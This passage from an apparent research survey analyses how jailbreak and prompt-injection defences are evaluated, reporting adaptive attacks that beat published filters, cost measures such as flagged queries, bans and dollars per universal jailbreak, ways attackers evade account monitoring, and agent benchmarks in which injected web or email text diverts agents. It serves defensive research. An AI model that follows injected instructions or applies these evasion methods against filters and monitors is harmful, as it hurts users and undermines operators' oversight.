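Tramèr used the theorem to check whether published claims were plausible. One detector was reported to be robust on 75% of pictures at a distance of 2.9. If that were true, a classifier would exist that was robust on 75% of pictures at a distance of 1.45, but the best known classifier was robust on only 30% at that distance. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier far better than any that existed. Most of the designers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several of them.

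The classifier that the theorem constructs can't be built in practice, because it would take impossibly long to search every picture within a given distance. A fast detector could therefore exist without a fast classifier. Tramèr doubts that this explains the published results, because the known obstacle to robust classifiers is a lack of training data rather than computing time, and the construction needs no additional data.

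The proof also works only if distance is measured so that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Tramèr points out that the usual way of measuring stickers placed on a picture, by their size, doesn't meet this condition. Jailbreaks are even harder to fit into the theorem, because there is no agreed way to measure the distance between a harmful request and a version of it inside a story, and the two may share hardly any words.

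For language models, then, the theorem supports premise 4's critics only by analogy. A simpler reason to expect a similar result is that a filter that blocks prompts makes much the same judgement that safety training was supposed to teach the model to make when refusing requests. The filter may be more accurate because it can specialise, but it still relies on a learned judgement about text, and an attacker can look for its mistakes just as they would look for the model's.

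### Adaptive tests of language-model defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this kind in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adapting their methods to each one. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For example, two defences that make the user's own request more prominent in the prompt let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but over 95% of the adaptive ones.

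Four of the defences were filters, tested on prompt injection. The adaptive attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including Prompt Guard, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. The attacker could see each filter's confidence score, which few real services would reveal, so these figures may be higher than an outsider could achieve. But keeping a defence secret may not help much. Against another defence, MELON, the attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of how the defence worked and 95% with full knowledge.

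Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants. The automated attack succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, and at least one participant succeeded in each of them. This shows that each defence could be beaten by someone, but not that a typical participant could do it.

Adaptive testing has also defeated layered language-model filters that had completely stopped a static attack, as McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found in *STACK*.

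*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) made a similar comparison and found that attack success rates against defences that did well on static tests reached up to 50% under adaptive attack. This gap is harder to interpret because the static rates come from 420 cases and the adaptive ones from 40 chosen for being vulnerable, so some of the increase may come from the choice of cases. The paper used the smaller set because running every adaptive attack on every case would have cost too much.

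Despite the effort involved, researchers increasingly expect adaptive tests. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls them "a prerequisite for credible LLM-safety claims". *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of how well several defences work together, reports results only from attackers who know the defence they face. It warns that worse results don't mean the original designers' published figures were wrong, because this test is harder than theirs.

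### What adaptation costs the attacker

Most of these studies weren't designed to measure how much effort an attacker needs to adapt. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they think a defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours doesn't provide real security. This is the normal standard in computer security, where designers assume that the attacker knows the system. But needing a cluster for a day would stop most people who want help with a phishing email.

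A defender of premise 4 can therefore accept all the results above and still argue that detection deserves some weight. The argument has three parts, some better supported than others.

Adapting an attack to a filter takes effort. GCG already needs about 256,000 queries to a model to produce one 20-token suffix, and an additional constraint can make the search longer, as the test with model-based perplexity showed. Someone also has to understand the defence well enough to design the attack. Even experts like Carlini and Wagner needed more than one attempt at the hardest detector they faced. But some adaptations are small. *Revisiting JBShield* describes a case in which researchers reached 100% success against a well-known defence after changing three things in the attack that the defence's designers had used, though that attack requires access to the model's internals.

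Adapting to a filter may also weaken the attack. The loss was large in 2023, but only 4 to 7 percentage points in the tests by Boreiko and colleagues. Attacks that rewrite a request in ordinary prose may lose hardly any strength, as Xin and colleagues' small test with OpenAI's filter suggests.

The reply's strongest argument is that many attackers won't adapt. They copy a prompt from a website, try it and give up if it fails. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful against unsophisticated and opportunistic attackers, and recommend them as part of a larger defence.

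However, one skilled person can do the work for many others. Jain and colleagues note that attackers can develop a suffix on an open model and then use it on commercial ones. If an adapted jailbreak works for most requests and its author publishes it, other users only have to copy it. The defender can respond by training the filter on the published version, so the effort needed to adapt depends on how quickly attackers and defenders respond to each other. It also depends on what the attacker loses with each blocked attempt, which a filter's detection rate doesn't measure.

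The skill needed to adapt an attack may be falling too. Nasr and colleagues used language models to propose and improve attacks automatically. These automated attacks were less reliable than people in 2025, but language models have become much more capable since then, so the comparison is worth repeating.

### When a static test is still informative

A static test can reveal that a filter is weak, even though a good result may not be informative. A filter that misses an attack that wasn't designed to evade it is very unlikely to do better against someone who is trying to. Tehabsim and colleagues used only published attacks for this reason, and still found large gaps. Their tests exposed a serious weakness in MTK, a detector that looks for signs of a jailbreak in the model's internal activity. On Llama-3, it flagged 97% of a set of harmful prompts without their gibberish suffix and less than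 1% of them with it. The same suffix that exposes the attack to a perplexity filter happened to hide it from MTK.

Static tests are also suitable for measuring false positives, since ordinary users aren't trying to evade the filter, but the harmless prompts must resemble real traffic. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold of a windowed perplexity filter to flag 5% of the prompts in a tidy collection of instructions, the filter flagged 12% to 17% of the prompts from real users.

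A good result on a static test is some evidence that a filter stops attackers who only copy existing jailbreaks. Its relevance to the overall danger depends on how common those attackers are. For example, the random-search attack had a success rate of about 0% in its original form and 82% after adaptation. If one attacker in ten uses the adapted version and the rest use the original, the average success rate is about 8%. If half use the adapted version, it is 41%. A static test of the original version would show a success rate near zero in both cases. To give a caught attack the right weight, benchmark designers would need to know the proportion of attackers who adapt, and none of these studies measured it.

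## Counting blocked attempts, banned accounts and money spent

An attacker who adapts a jailbreak to a filter usually has to test it, and an operator can see every attempt on its own service. The attacker may lose time, money or an account when an attempt is blocked. If these losses are large enough, premise 4 of the argument for counting detection could hold even though skilled attackers eventually get past most filters. Researchers have tried to measure the losses in bans, flagged attempts, calls to the model, dollars and hours of work.

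### Detection across many attempts

An operator that looks at a whole account can use signals that are too weak to justify blocking a single prompt. Suppose a filter flags 5% of attack prompts and 0.5% of harmless ones, and the operator bans any account that collects four flags within 100 prompts. If the flags are independent, someone who sends 100 attack prompts has a 74% chance of being banned, and someone who sends 100 harmless ones has about a 0.2% chance. Real flags aren't independent, though. A toxicology student may ask many questions that resemble attacks and collect flags much faster than the average user.

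A series of attempts can also look suspicious even when no single attempt does. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) used this idea in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* to protect image classifiers that customers access over the internet. An attacker who can't see inside such a classifier typically sends it many slightly different versions of one picture and watches how the label changes. Each version looks ordinary, but few honest customers send long runs of near-copies.

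The detector stores each account's recent pictures as short lists of numbers, produced by a neural network that gives similar-looking pictures similar numbers. Comparing pixels directly would be easy to evade, since rotating a picture slightly changes most of them. When a new picture arrives, the detector finds the most similar ones in the account's history and averages their distances from it. If the average falls below a threshold, the operator cancels the account.

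Chen and colleagues measure the defence by the number of detections before the attack succeeds. The attacker loses an account with each detection, so an attack that is detected 30 times before succeeding needs 31 accounts. ASR doesn't reflect these losses, because a patient attacker might succeed every time with or without the detector. The measure assumes that attackers can't open accounts freely, for example because each one requires a phone number or a valid credit card.

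The defence's designers also tried attacks that disguise the similarity between queries, and the detector remained effective. This is limited evidence, since they were testing their own defence.

False alarms are a bigger problem when a single one can get an account banned. The detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures at its threshold, and at that rate a customer who sends 1,000 unrelated pictures has a 63% chance of at least one flag. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate. The service could also wait for several flags before banning anyone, as in the example of the weak filter.

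The same approach might work against jailbreaks that rely on repetition, such as Best-of-N, which sends many random variations of one request. But ordinary chatbot users also rephrase a question several times when they dislike the answer, so near-copies are weaker evidence of an attack in a chat than in a stream of images.

### A price for each flagged query

Counting bans requires a specific rule for banning people. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, propose a more general measure, also developed for image classifiers. They define a flagged query as one that the classifier labels as bad, whether or not it really is. A puppy photo that the filter mistakes for pornography counts as flagged, and a pornographic picture that gets through does not. The attacker's cost is

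cost = total queries × c₀ + flagged queries × c_flagged,

where c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one. The total includes the flagged queries. Uploading ordinary pictures to a social network costs almost nothing, but a flagged picture can lead to a suspension or a ban.

The table compares two invented attacks. Each query costs one cent, and each flag costs a further $5 on average in lost accounts.

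| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Total queries | 100 | 400 |
| Flagged queries | 60 | 10 |
| Cost of all queries | $1 | $4 |
| Extra cost of flags | $300 | $50 |
| Total cost | $301 | $54 |

Attack B sends four times as many queries as attack A but is much cheaper. It needs 300 more queries and raises 50 fewer flags, so it is cheaper whenever a flag costs more than six times as much as a query. A benchmark that counted only queries would rank A first whatever a flag costs.

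Debenedetti and colleagues found that at least half the queries in five well-known attacks on image classifiers would have been flagged. They then redesigned several attacks to make fewer flagged queries in exchange for more unflagged ones. The tradeoff resembles a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with drops as queries and broken eggs as flagged queries. In a building with 1,000 floors, repeatedly halving the range takes about ten drops but may break an egg on each one. Climbing one floor at a time from the bottom breaks only one egg but may take 1,000 drops.

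A stealthier version of the RayS attack cut flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 but raised unflagged ones by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4. It also worked against a commercial detector of sexual images, where it cut flags by a factor of 2.2. The trade-off was much worse for HopSkipJump, where flags fell by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 while unflagged queries rose by a factor of 350 to 1,400. An attacker would accept that only if a flagged query did them roughly a thousand times as much harm as an unflagged one.

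A redesigned version of a third attack, OPT, sent more queries in total than two newer attacks but had fewer flagged. So counting flagged queries instead of all queries can change the ranking in practice, as well as in an invented example.

Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both counts, because the costs are hard to estimate and vary between services. This would suit a jailbreak benchmark, since readers could apply their own prices. But the benchmark would first have to define a flag. An image filter either flags a picture or lets it through, while a chatbot can also refuse a prompt that no filter has flagged. Operators may differ on whether to add that refusal to the account's record.

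The formula also assigns the same cost to every flag. If an operator bans an account at its tenth flag, an attacker loses no account after nine flags but loses one after the tenth. An average cost per flag is reasonable for attacks with hundreds of flags but misleading for attacks with only a few.

### Giving every attack the same number of calls

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, compare jailbreaks by limiting how many responses each attack may draw from the target model. They call each response a target call. One reason for the limit is that repeated attacks on a real service can lead to rate limits, warnings or suspension. The main measure is

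ASR@B = goals reached within B target calls ÷ all goals tested.

They gave eleven attacks up to 100 calls for each of 200 HarmBench requests, on five models. The order of the attacks depended on the limit. These are the results for the rewriting attack TAP and for Best-of-N on the model Llama-3.1-8B:

| Attack | ASR within 5 calls | ASR within 100 calls | Average calls used, limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
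| TAP | 60.5% | 91.5% | 16.2 |
| Best-of-N | 43.5% | 96.0% | 27.4 |

TAP is therefore a bigger threat than Best-of-N to a service that suspends accounts after a few attempts. If attackers can make 100 calls, Best-of-N does slightly better. An ASR measured at only one of these limits would not show that the ranking changes.

But the protocol counts every call equally, whether or not a filter would flag it. Best-of-N's random changes may well make its prompts easier to flag than TAP's ordinary prose. If so, TAP's advantage on a monitored service would be larger than in the table. To find out, researchers could run a filter over the prompts and responses they already have and count the flags before each success.

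He et al. also count calls to the attacker's own model, which an operator can't see. The most successful attack, ReNeLLM, uses such a model to rewrite the request and place it inside a scenario. It reached an average ASR of 98.7% with an average of only 3.9 target calls, but it did a lot of rewriting before it contacted the target. CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, uses no attacker model. One of its fixed templates succeeded on 62% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B on the first call.

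Account monitoring is less useful against attacks that succeed almost at once, since an account that sends four prompts has hardly any history. It should be most useful against slow attacks such as Best-of-N. To stop fast attacks, the operator needs a filter that can detect them from individual prompts or answers. Existing classifiers may recognise a fixed template easily, but Fair-ASR doesn't test this.

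Fast attacks also work on some newer models. He and colleagues combined several inexpensive methods into an attack that succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5 within 20 calls, as scored by a different judge.

### A discount for extra calls

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, build the number of calls into the score, on the grounds that each call gives the operator another chance to detect the attack. Their score for each goal is

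max(0, S − 0.2 × (K ÷ N)²),

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, K is the number of calls after the first, and N is the maximum number of extra calls. The cost-aware ASR is the average over all goals. A success at the first call scores 1, a success halfway to the limit scores 0.95, and a success at the limit scores 0.8. The discount therefore never removes more than a fifth of the credit for a success.

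The attacks tested were GCG, which uses gibberish; PAIR, which rewords the request; and PAP, which rewrites it once in persuasive language. PAP needs only one call, so its two scores are equal.

| Model | GCG: ASR | GCG: cost-aware | PAIR: ASR | PAIR: cost-aware | PAP: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 54.0% | 45.3% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 16.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.0% | 39.0% | 31.0% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
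| Zephyr-7B | 53.0% | 45.1% | 60.0% | 48.0% | 60.8% |

PAIR's discounted score is exactly 80% of its ASR on all three models, so every successful run must have received the maximum discount. Menon and Cheng say that PAIR used its full budget of 20 rounds throughout. The discounted score therefore contains no information about how quickly PAIR succeeded.

GCG typically used around 200 steps but lost only 15% to 16% of its score, because the formula compares each attack with its own limit (250 steps for GCG) rather than a common one. An operator watching for repeated attempts would care about the absolute number of steps.

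An operator also wouldn't see most of those GCG steps. GCG needs access to a model's parameters, so the attacker runs the search on a private copy and might send a hosted service only the finished prompt. The discount therefore lowers GCG's score for queries that nobody could have monitored.

On Mistral-7B, the discount moves PAIR from six points ahead of PAP to 0.2 points behind. With a maximum discount of 0.19 instead of 0.2, PAIR would have stayed ahead. The 0.2 isn't based on any measurement of bans or filters, and Menon and Cheng leave the effectiveness of particular detection mechanisms to later work. They also recommend reporting the ordinary ASR beside the new score, which at least lets readers see the result without the discount.

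A maximum discount of a fifth may be far too small for a service that bans people quickly. An attack that got 20 of its user's accounts banned would still keep at least 80% of its credit. For an open-weight model, which nobody monitors, even a small discount for detectability is hard to justify.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures cost in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested hosted models through the companies' APIs, so the results reflect any filters the companies apply there. They built 1,500 attack variants from 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

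The test set has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every variant on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers used three rounds:

1. Each variant faces eight requests per domain and must succeed on at least half of a domain's requests to continue there.
2. It then faces 24 different requests from that domain, again with a pass mark of half.
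3. It finally faces all 72. If it succeeds on at least 75%, it counts as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

The main results are from July 2026. The counts include every variant that was universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert-chosen variants | Average cost per jailbreak found by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
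| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found below an estimated $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found below an estimated $14,000 |

The difference between the two pairs of models is far too large to be explained by the automated judge's errors. Compared with human labels, the judge missed 23.6% of successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. Two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks.

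The $58 is the total spent on Grok divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding the first: $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore overstates the result when it describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked across every domain.

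The two methods can also rank domains differently. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by average cost, which the announcement gives as $24, but it is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed when measured by the cost of a first jailbreak. Near-duplicates could explain this, because they lower the average cost without making the first success much easier to find. The order of the models is more stable and stayed the same when the researchers varied the assumptions behind the estimate.

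#### What the dollars pay for

The estimate for a first jailbreak imagines an attacker who tests each candidate on eight requests, discards it if it succeeds on fewer than half, and otherwise runs a longer test of 103 attempts in total. Apart from a correction for near-duplicates, the cost is

price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one works.

Suppose an attempt costs four cents, one candidate in ten passes the short test, and one in 20 is universal. The attacker makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate on average, or 350 in all, and spends $14.

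The price per attempt covers only the tokens the model processes. The formula has no term for bans, replacement accounts or identity checks, so it amounts to the first half of Debenedetti and colleagues' formula. Even a modest price per flag could make up most of the total. If filters flagged half of the 350 attempts and each flag cost the attacker $1 in replacement accounts, the total would be $189 instead of $14.

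FAR.AI already has some of the data for such an estimate. It sent the harmful requests without any jailbreak and recorded how often each service blocked a request before the model generated anything. For Claude Fable 5, the rate was 100% in every domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro's service blocked at least 97% of biological requests but none of the cyber ones. A good jailbreak would presumably trigger fewer blocks. Counting the blocks for each attack variant would show how many warnings an operator gets before an attacker finds a variant that works.

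Adding ban costs could also change the gaps between models, because token prices don't reflect differences in how companies block requests and ban accounts. One company might block few requests but ban people quickly, while another might block everything but let the same account continue.

The $14,000 figure is less precise than it looks and is probably best read as a rough bound for this particular pool of attacks. It comes from a standard rule that if none of n random candidates works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in n would. Timm and colleagues report the same bound of $14,200 for both of the stronger models, and it barely changes when the attacker skips the short test. But their formula implies that the bound should depend on each model's token price and fall sharply when the short test eliminates nearly every candidate.

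#### Why the leaderboard uses only static attacks

All 1,500 variants are static, though some include a scripted follow-up message. Timm and colleagues exclude dynamic attacks, which repeatedly change a prompt based on the target's responses. Each dynamic attack requires its own search on the live model, which they judged too expensive to repeat across so many variants and requests. They acknowledge that dynamic attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, so the two scores of zero show resistance to known static attacks, not to attackers who adapt.

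Bans should matter most for dynamic attacks, which need many calls to the same service. But the cost of a ban would also matter to someone looking for a working static variant, who sends many failed attempts, as in the 350-attempt example.

FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as companies release new models, but the July results predate several current ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results from November 2026. For requests about chemical weapons, a single attack attempt had a 5.7% chance of succeeding against Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would raise these chances to 69% and 25%. The real increase is probably smaller because some requests are harder than others. A one-attempt score also doesn't measure whether anyone could make 20 attempts before losing the account.

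### Hours of expert work

Token costs also leave out the attacker's skill and time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures how long expert red-teamers need to find a universal jailbreak. It compares two systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. Breaking the first system took 10 minutes because a publicly known jailbreak worked. The second required a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours to find, about forty times as long.

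The resulting attacks performed similarly, so a table of final success rates would have made the two systems look almost equally vulnerable. The time experts needed shows an improvement that ASR doesn't measure. It also captures part of what premise 4 means by "cheaply", since most people who want help with a weapon can't do what an expert red-teamer does in seven hours. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

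The effort a jailbreak takes varies by subject as well as by system. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies gives a time of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A company that publishes results only for its best-defended category could therefore make its service look much safer than it is in other categories, such as fraud.

By the time it published the report, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, including those with strong safeguards. Unlike FAR.AI's toolkit, its testers could invent new attacks. The systems they tested were also older than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the findings don't contradict the leaderboard's zeros, but they suggest caution about treating a zero as evidence that no jailbreak exists.

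Expert time is harder to reproduce than a count of calls. A different expert might have found the second jailbreak in two hours or twenty, and someone who has already broken a similar system has an advantage. Search time also excludes time lost to bans unless researchers add it, as Clymer and colleagues do in their hypothetical safety case. If the seven-hour search had led to 20 bans and each replacement account had taken two hours to obtain, the attack would have taken 47 hours.

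Industry groups have begun to include effort in broader ratings of how serious a jailbreak is. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Anthropic has also published an early draft of a severity framework. An attack can take a lot of effort to discover but little to deploy, so a benchmark should keep the two separate.

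### What the counts leave out

All these measures are least reliable when the attacker can replace accounts cheaply. Debenedetti and colleagues note that people can get around bans by buying several accounts. If a stolen account costs $2 and is banned after ten flags, each flag costs the attacker 20 cents, and the rightful owner loses the account. Identity checks make new accounts harder to open, but they don't help much against the theft of accounts that have already passed them. An attacker with many accounts can also spread attempts across them from the start, so that each has a short history. Chen and colleagues' detector could miss this pattern because it keeps a separate history for every account.

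Money may also be the wrong unit for some attackers. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon might worry far more about being reported to the police than about losing a $20 subscription. The flagged-query formula can include that risk as a very large c_flagged, but nobody has a good estimate of that value. Losing an account with years of conversations might be enough to deter a teenager who is curious about jailbreaks.

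Practising an attack on another model is a more basic problem, because the operator never sees the failed attempts. Someone who makes 500 attempts on a private copy and one on a hosted service has at most one flagged query on that service. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can't catch an attack developed entirely offline, and suggest combining it with a defence against transferred attacks. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast episode from September 2026, describes jailbreaks that people found on small open-weight models and that worked directly on leading systems.

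Detection still matters when attackers can practise on another model, because not every jailbreak transfers. A benchmark could measure how much practice helps by letting attackers develop jailbreaks on an open model, then counting the calls they make and the flags they trigger on the hosted one. Fair-ASR develops every attack directly on the target, so it probably overestimates how many suspicious attempts a careful attacker would make.

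Attackers can also divide their attempts between companies, so that no operator sees them all. FAR.AI expects people refused by one service to try others, so it thinks overall security depends on the weakest accessible models. An attacker may never need to break the best-defended service. In that case, the difficulty of breaking it protects that company's model but doesn't prevent the harm.

Outside researchers rarely know how much a flag hinders an attacker, because they don't know the rules for banning people. Companies have a good reason to keep these rules secret, since an attacker who knew that the tenth flag led to a ban could stop at nine. Chen and colleagues suggest delaying a ban by a random number of queries so the attacker can't tell which query triggered it. Researchers could try to infer the rules by getting accounts banned, but a service's terms may prohibit such tests, and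 the rules could change afterwards.

Outsiders may not be able to count the flags either. Senders can see that a request was blocked, but not that a flag was silently added to their account's record, so the number of visible blocks is only a minimum for the number of flagged queries. The operator has the complete logs and knows its own rules, so it could calculate how many accounts it would have banned during an attack. An independent benchmark can usually report only the attempts and the visible blocks.

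## When detection comes after the harm

Premise 5 of the argument for counting detection is that detection comes in time to prevent the harm. That depends on when the check happens and whether anyone can still stop or repair the harm by then.

### Before, during and after an answer

If an input filter blocks a prompt, the model produces no harmful text in response. An output filter can also act in time if the service holds back the answer until the filter has checked all of it, but users then wait longer for the first words.

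If the service displays the answer while the model is still writing, the filter may stop the answer partway, as Anthropic's classifiers do. The benefit depends on what the user has read by then. Suppose the dangerous detail falls between the 200th and 300th tokens. Stopping the answer at token 150 prevents the harm, but stopping it at token 350 doesn't. A detection rate counts both answers as caught, as some of Cunningham and colleagues' tests did. A benchmark can avoid this problem by showing the judge only the text that reached the user.

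Account monitoring usually acts later still, often after the user has read all the answers.

### Harms that later detection can still prevent

In most jailbreak benchmarks, the attacker tries to get a single piece of text, such as a phishing email. Banning the attacker the next day may prevent a second email, but the attacker still has the first. For goals like this, later detection shouldn't lower the attack's score.

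An attack success rate (ASR) measures whether the attacker got the answer, and later detection doesn't change that. Later detection might still prevent harm. A phishing email harms nobody until someone sends it, and a person who has obtained instructions for a weapon still has to build it, so a report to the police might stop them. This is a good reason to include later detection in an estimate of danger in use.

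Detection after an answer has been given is more useful against projects that need many answers. Suppose a project needs 40 harmful answers over several weeks, and after each one there is a 10% chance that a reviewer notices and bans the user. The user gets the last answer only if the first 39 go unnoticed, which has a probability of 0.9³⁹, or about 1.6%, while someone who needs only one answer always gets it. The real difference is smaller, because a banned user keeps the earlier answers and may continue under another account. To measure the difference, a benchmark would have to test the whole project, because testing the 40 requests separately would count as 40 successes.

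Let D be the chance that someone detects the attack, and R the average share of the harm that they can still prevent or undo at that point. Detection then reduces the expected harm by D × R. With D at 95% and R at 60%, the reduction is 57%. If R is zero, even perfect detection does not reduce the harm. A filter's detection rate is an estimate of D, but R depends on the kind of harm and on how quickly someone responds.

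### Agents that read untrusted text

R varies most for AI agents, which are language models that use tools for tasks such as answering email or paying bills. A prompt injection hidden in a web page or email can make an agent send the attacker money or private files. The user is the victim, and the harm usually comes from an action, which a check can stop before the agent takes it.

In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of such attacks with 97 user tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging environments. They combined the tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases, and they report three measures:

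- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- The targeted ASR is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

One of the defences they tested is a small classifier that reads everything the agent's tools return and aborts the run if it detects an injection. The table compares it with two other defences, all on GPT-4o.

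| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Targeted ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Detector that aborts the run | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Limiting the agent to tools chosen in advance | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |

The detector reduced the targeted attack success rate by 50 points, but the agent completed two fifths fewer tasks when nobody was attacking it. Debenedetti and colleagues attribute the drop in completed tasks to false positives.

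Aborting the run also makes the user's task fail, even when the detector is right. Some attackers may want that, for instance to stop a company's agent from paying its bills. The benchmark measures this with an untargeted attack success rate (ASR), defined as one minus utility under attack. The detector raised this rate from 50% to 79%. A score that counted every detected attack as a failed attack would miss this harm.

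The last defence in the table limits which tools the agent can use instead of detecting attacks. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, it lists the tools it needs for the user's task, and it can't use any others. An agent that only has to read email therefore can't send any. This stopped about as many attacks as the detector without reducing the number of completed tasks. But it can't help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, as in 17% of the cases.

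Newer guards are designed to detect attacks early with fewer drawbacks. *StepGuard* (2026) places a guard model directly before each tool runs, the last point at which a check can prevent the action. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for web agents that has few false positives and adds no delay because it runs in parallel with the agent. A parallel guard prevents harm only if its verdict arrives before the agent acts, so the agent should wait for the verdict before taking irreversible actions such as payments.

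The agent can also ask the user before it acts. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tests a defence on AgentDojo. Under the default instructions, no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded, and the agent often put off financial actions whose details were incomplete. For the main tests, the researchers told the agent that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification. A benchmark that removes these questions measures the model's own resistance more clearly but leaves out a point at which a real user might notice the attack.

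### Diverting an agent and completing the attacker's goal

Many attacks on agents need several steps, so a monitor may have time to intervene after the agent has started to follow the attacker. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) measures separately whether an agent starts to follow the attacker and whether it completes the attacker's goal. Its web agents worked on working copies of GitLab, a site for software projects, and the forum Reddit. The attacker could only do what an ordinary user can, such as write a post or a comment. The benchmark has 84 tests, which combine each of 21 attacker goals with two user tasks and two ways of writing the injection.

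A language model judged from the agent's reasoning and actions whether the attack had diverted the agent from the user's task. A program then checked whether the site was in the state the attacker wanted. Depending on the model and defence, attacks diverted the agent in about 16% to 86% of tests but achieved the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%. OpenAI's o1 had the highest rates for both, at 85.7% and 16.7%. Claude Sonnet 3.7, when instructed to ignore commands in web pages, had rates of 50.0% and 3.6%.

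Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". When they labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand, they found that the agent first moved towards the attacker's goal in nearly half the cases. It then often clicked on something irrelevant or returned to the user's task.

The lower rate better estimates the harm from an unmonitored agent, while the higher rate measures how often a monitor would have something to detect. But the gap between them could close as agents become more capable. *ANGLER* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its tests of web agents. GPT-4o engaged with malicious pop-ups 83.3% of the time and completed the attacker's goal 42.3% of the time, so about half of the diversions ended in harm. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely engaged with pop-ups or other attacks placed in the web environment. But a separate type of attack, which the study calls direct prompt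 injection, still achieved the attacker's goal about a third of the time against each model.

An agent can also cause harm without achieving the attacker's goal. *Render Before Reading* points out that under AgentDojo's strict rule, an attack fails if the agent sends money to the wrong account. The user may still have lost the money, even though the attacker gets nothing. The paper therefore also reports a relaxed rate that includes attempts with wrong or missing details.

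Once the agent has finished, the value of detection depends on what the victim can still repair. WASP classifies its goals by type of security violation, which is a poor guide to how easily the victim can undo the results. The table gives a rough assessment of how reversible the results are for five of the goals.

| Attacker's goal in WASP | What the victim can do after noticing |
|---|---|
| Make the user's profile public | Make it private again, although people may have seen it |
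| Add the attacker as an owner of a project | Remove the attacker, who may already have copied the code |
| Change the account's email address to the attacker's | Change it back, if the attacker hasn't taken over the account |
| Delete a project | Restore it, if there is a backup |
| Send a list of blocked users to the attacker's site | Nothing |

If the user notices after ten minutes, R might be close to 1 for the public profile, but it is zero for the list of blocked users. Lowering the attack's score would be reasonable for the profile but not for the list. An average over all 21 goals would hide this difference.

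### Filters that nearly saturate the benchmarks

A filter that removes hidden instructions before the agent reads them acts before any harm is done, and it doesn't have to abort the user's task. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tested such a filter on four benchmarks. The filter, called the Sanitizer, is a language model that takes the user's request and a tool's output, and rewrites the output to remove anything that looks like an injection. The results below are for agents built on GPT-4o.

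| Benchmark | ASR, no defence | ASR with Sanitizer | Flaws they found in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0% | Some injections overwrite information that the user's task requires |
| τ-bench, with attacks added | 56.1% | 0% | None listed |
| InjecAgent | 8.3% | 0.3% | It doesn't measure whether the agent completes the user's task |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% | It forces the attacker's tools into the agent's selection |

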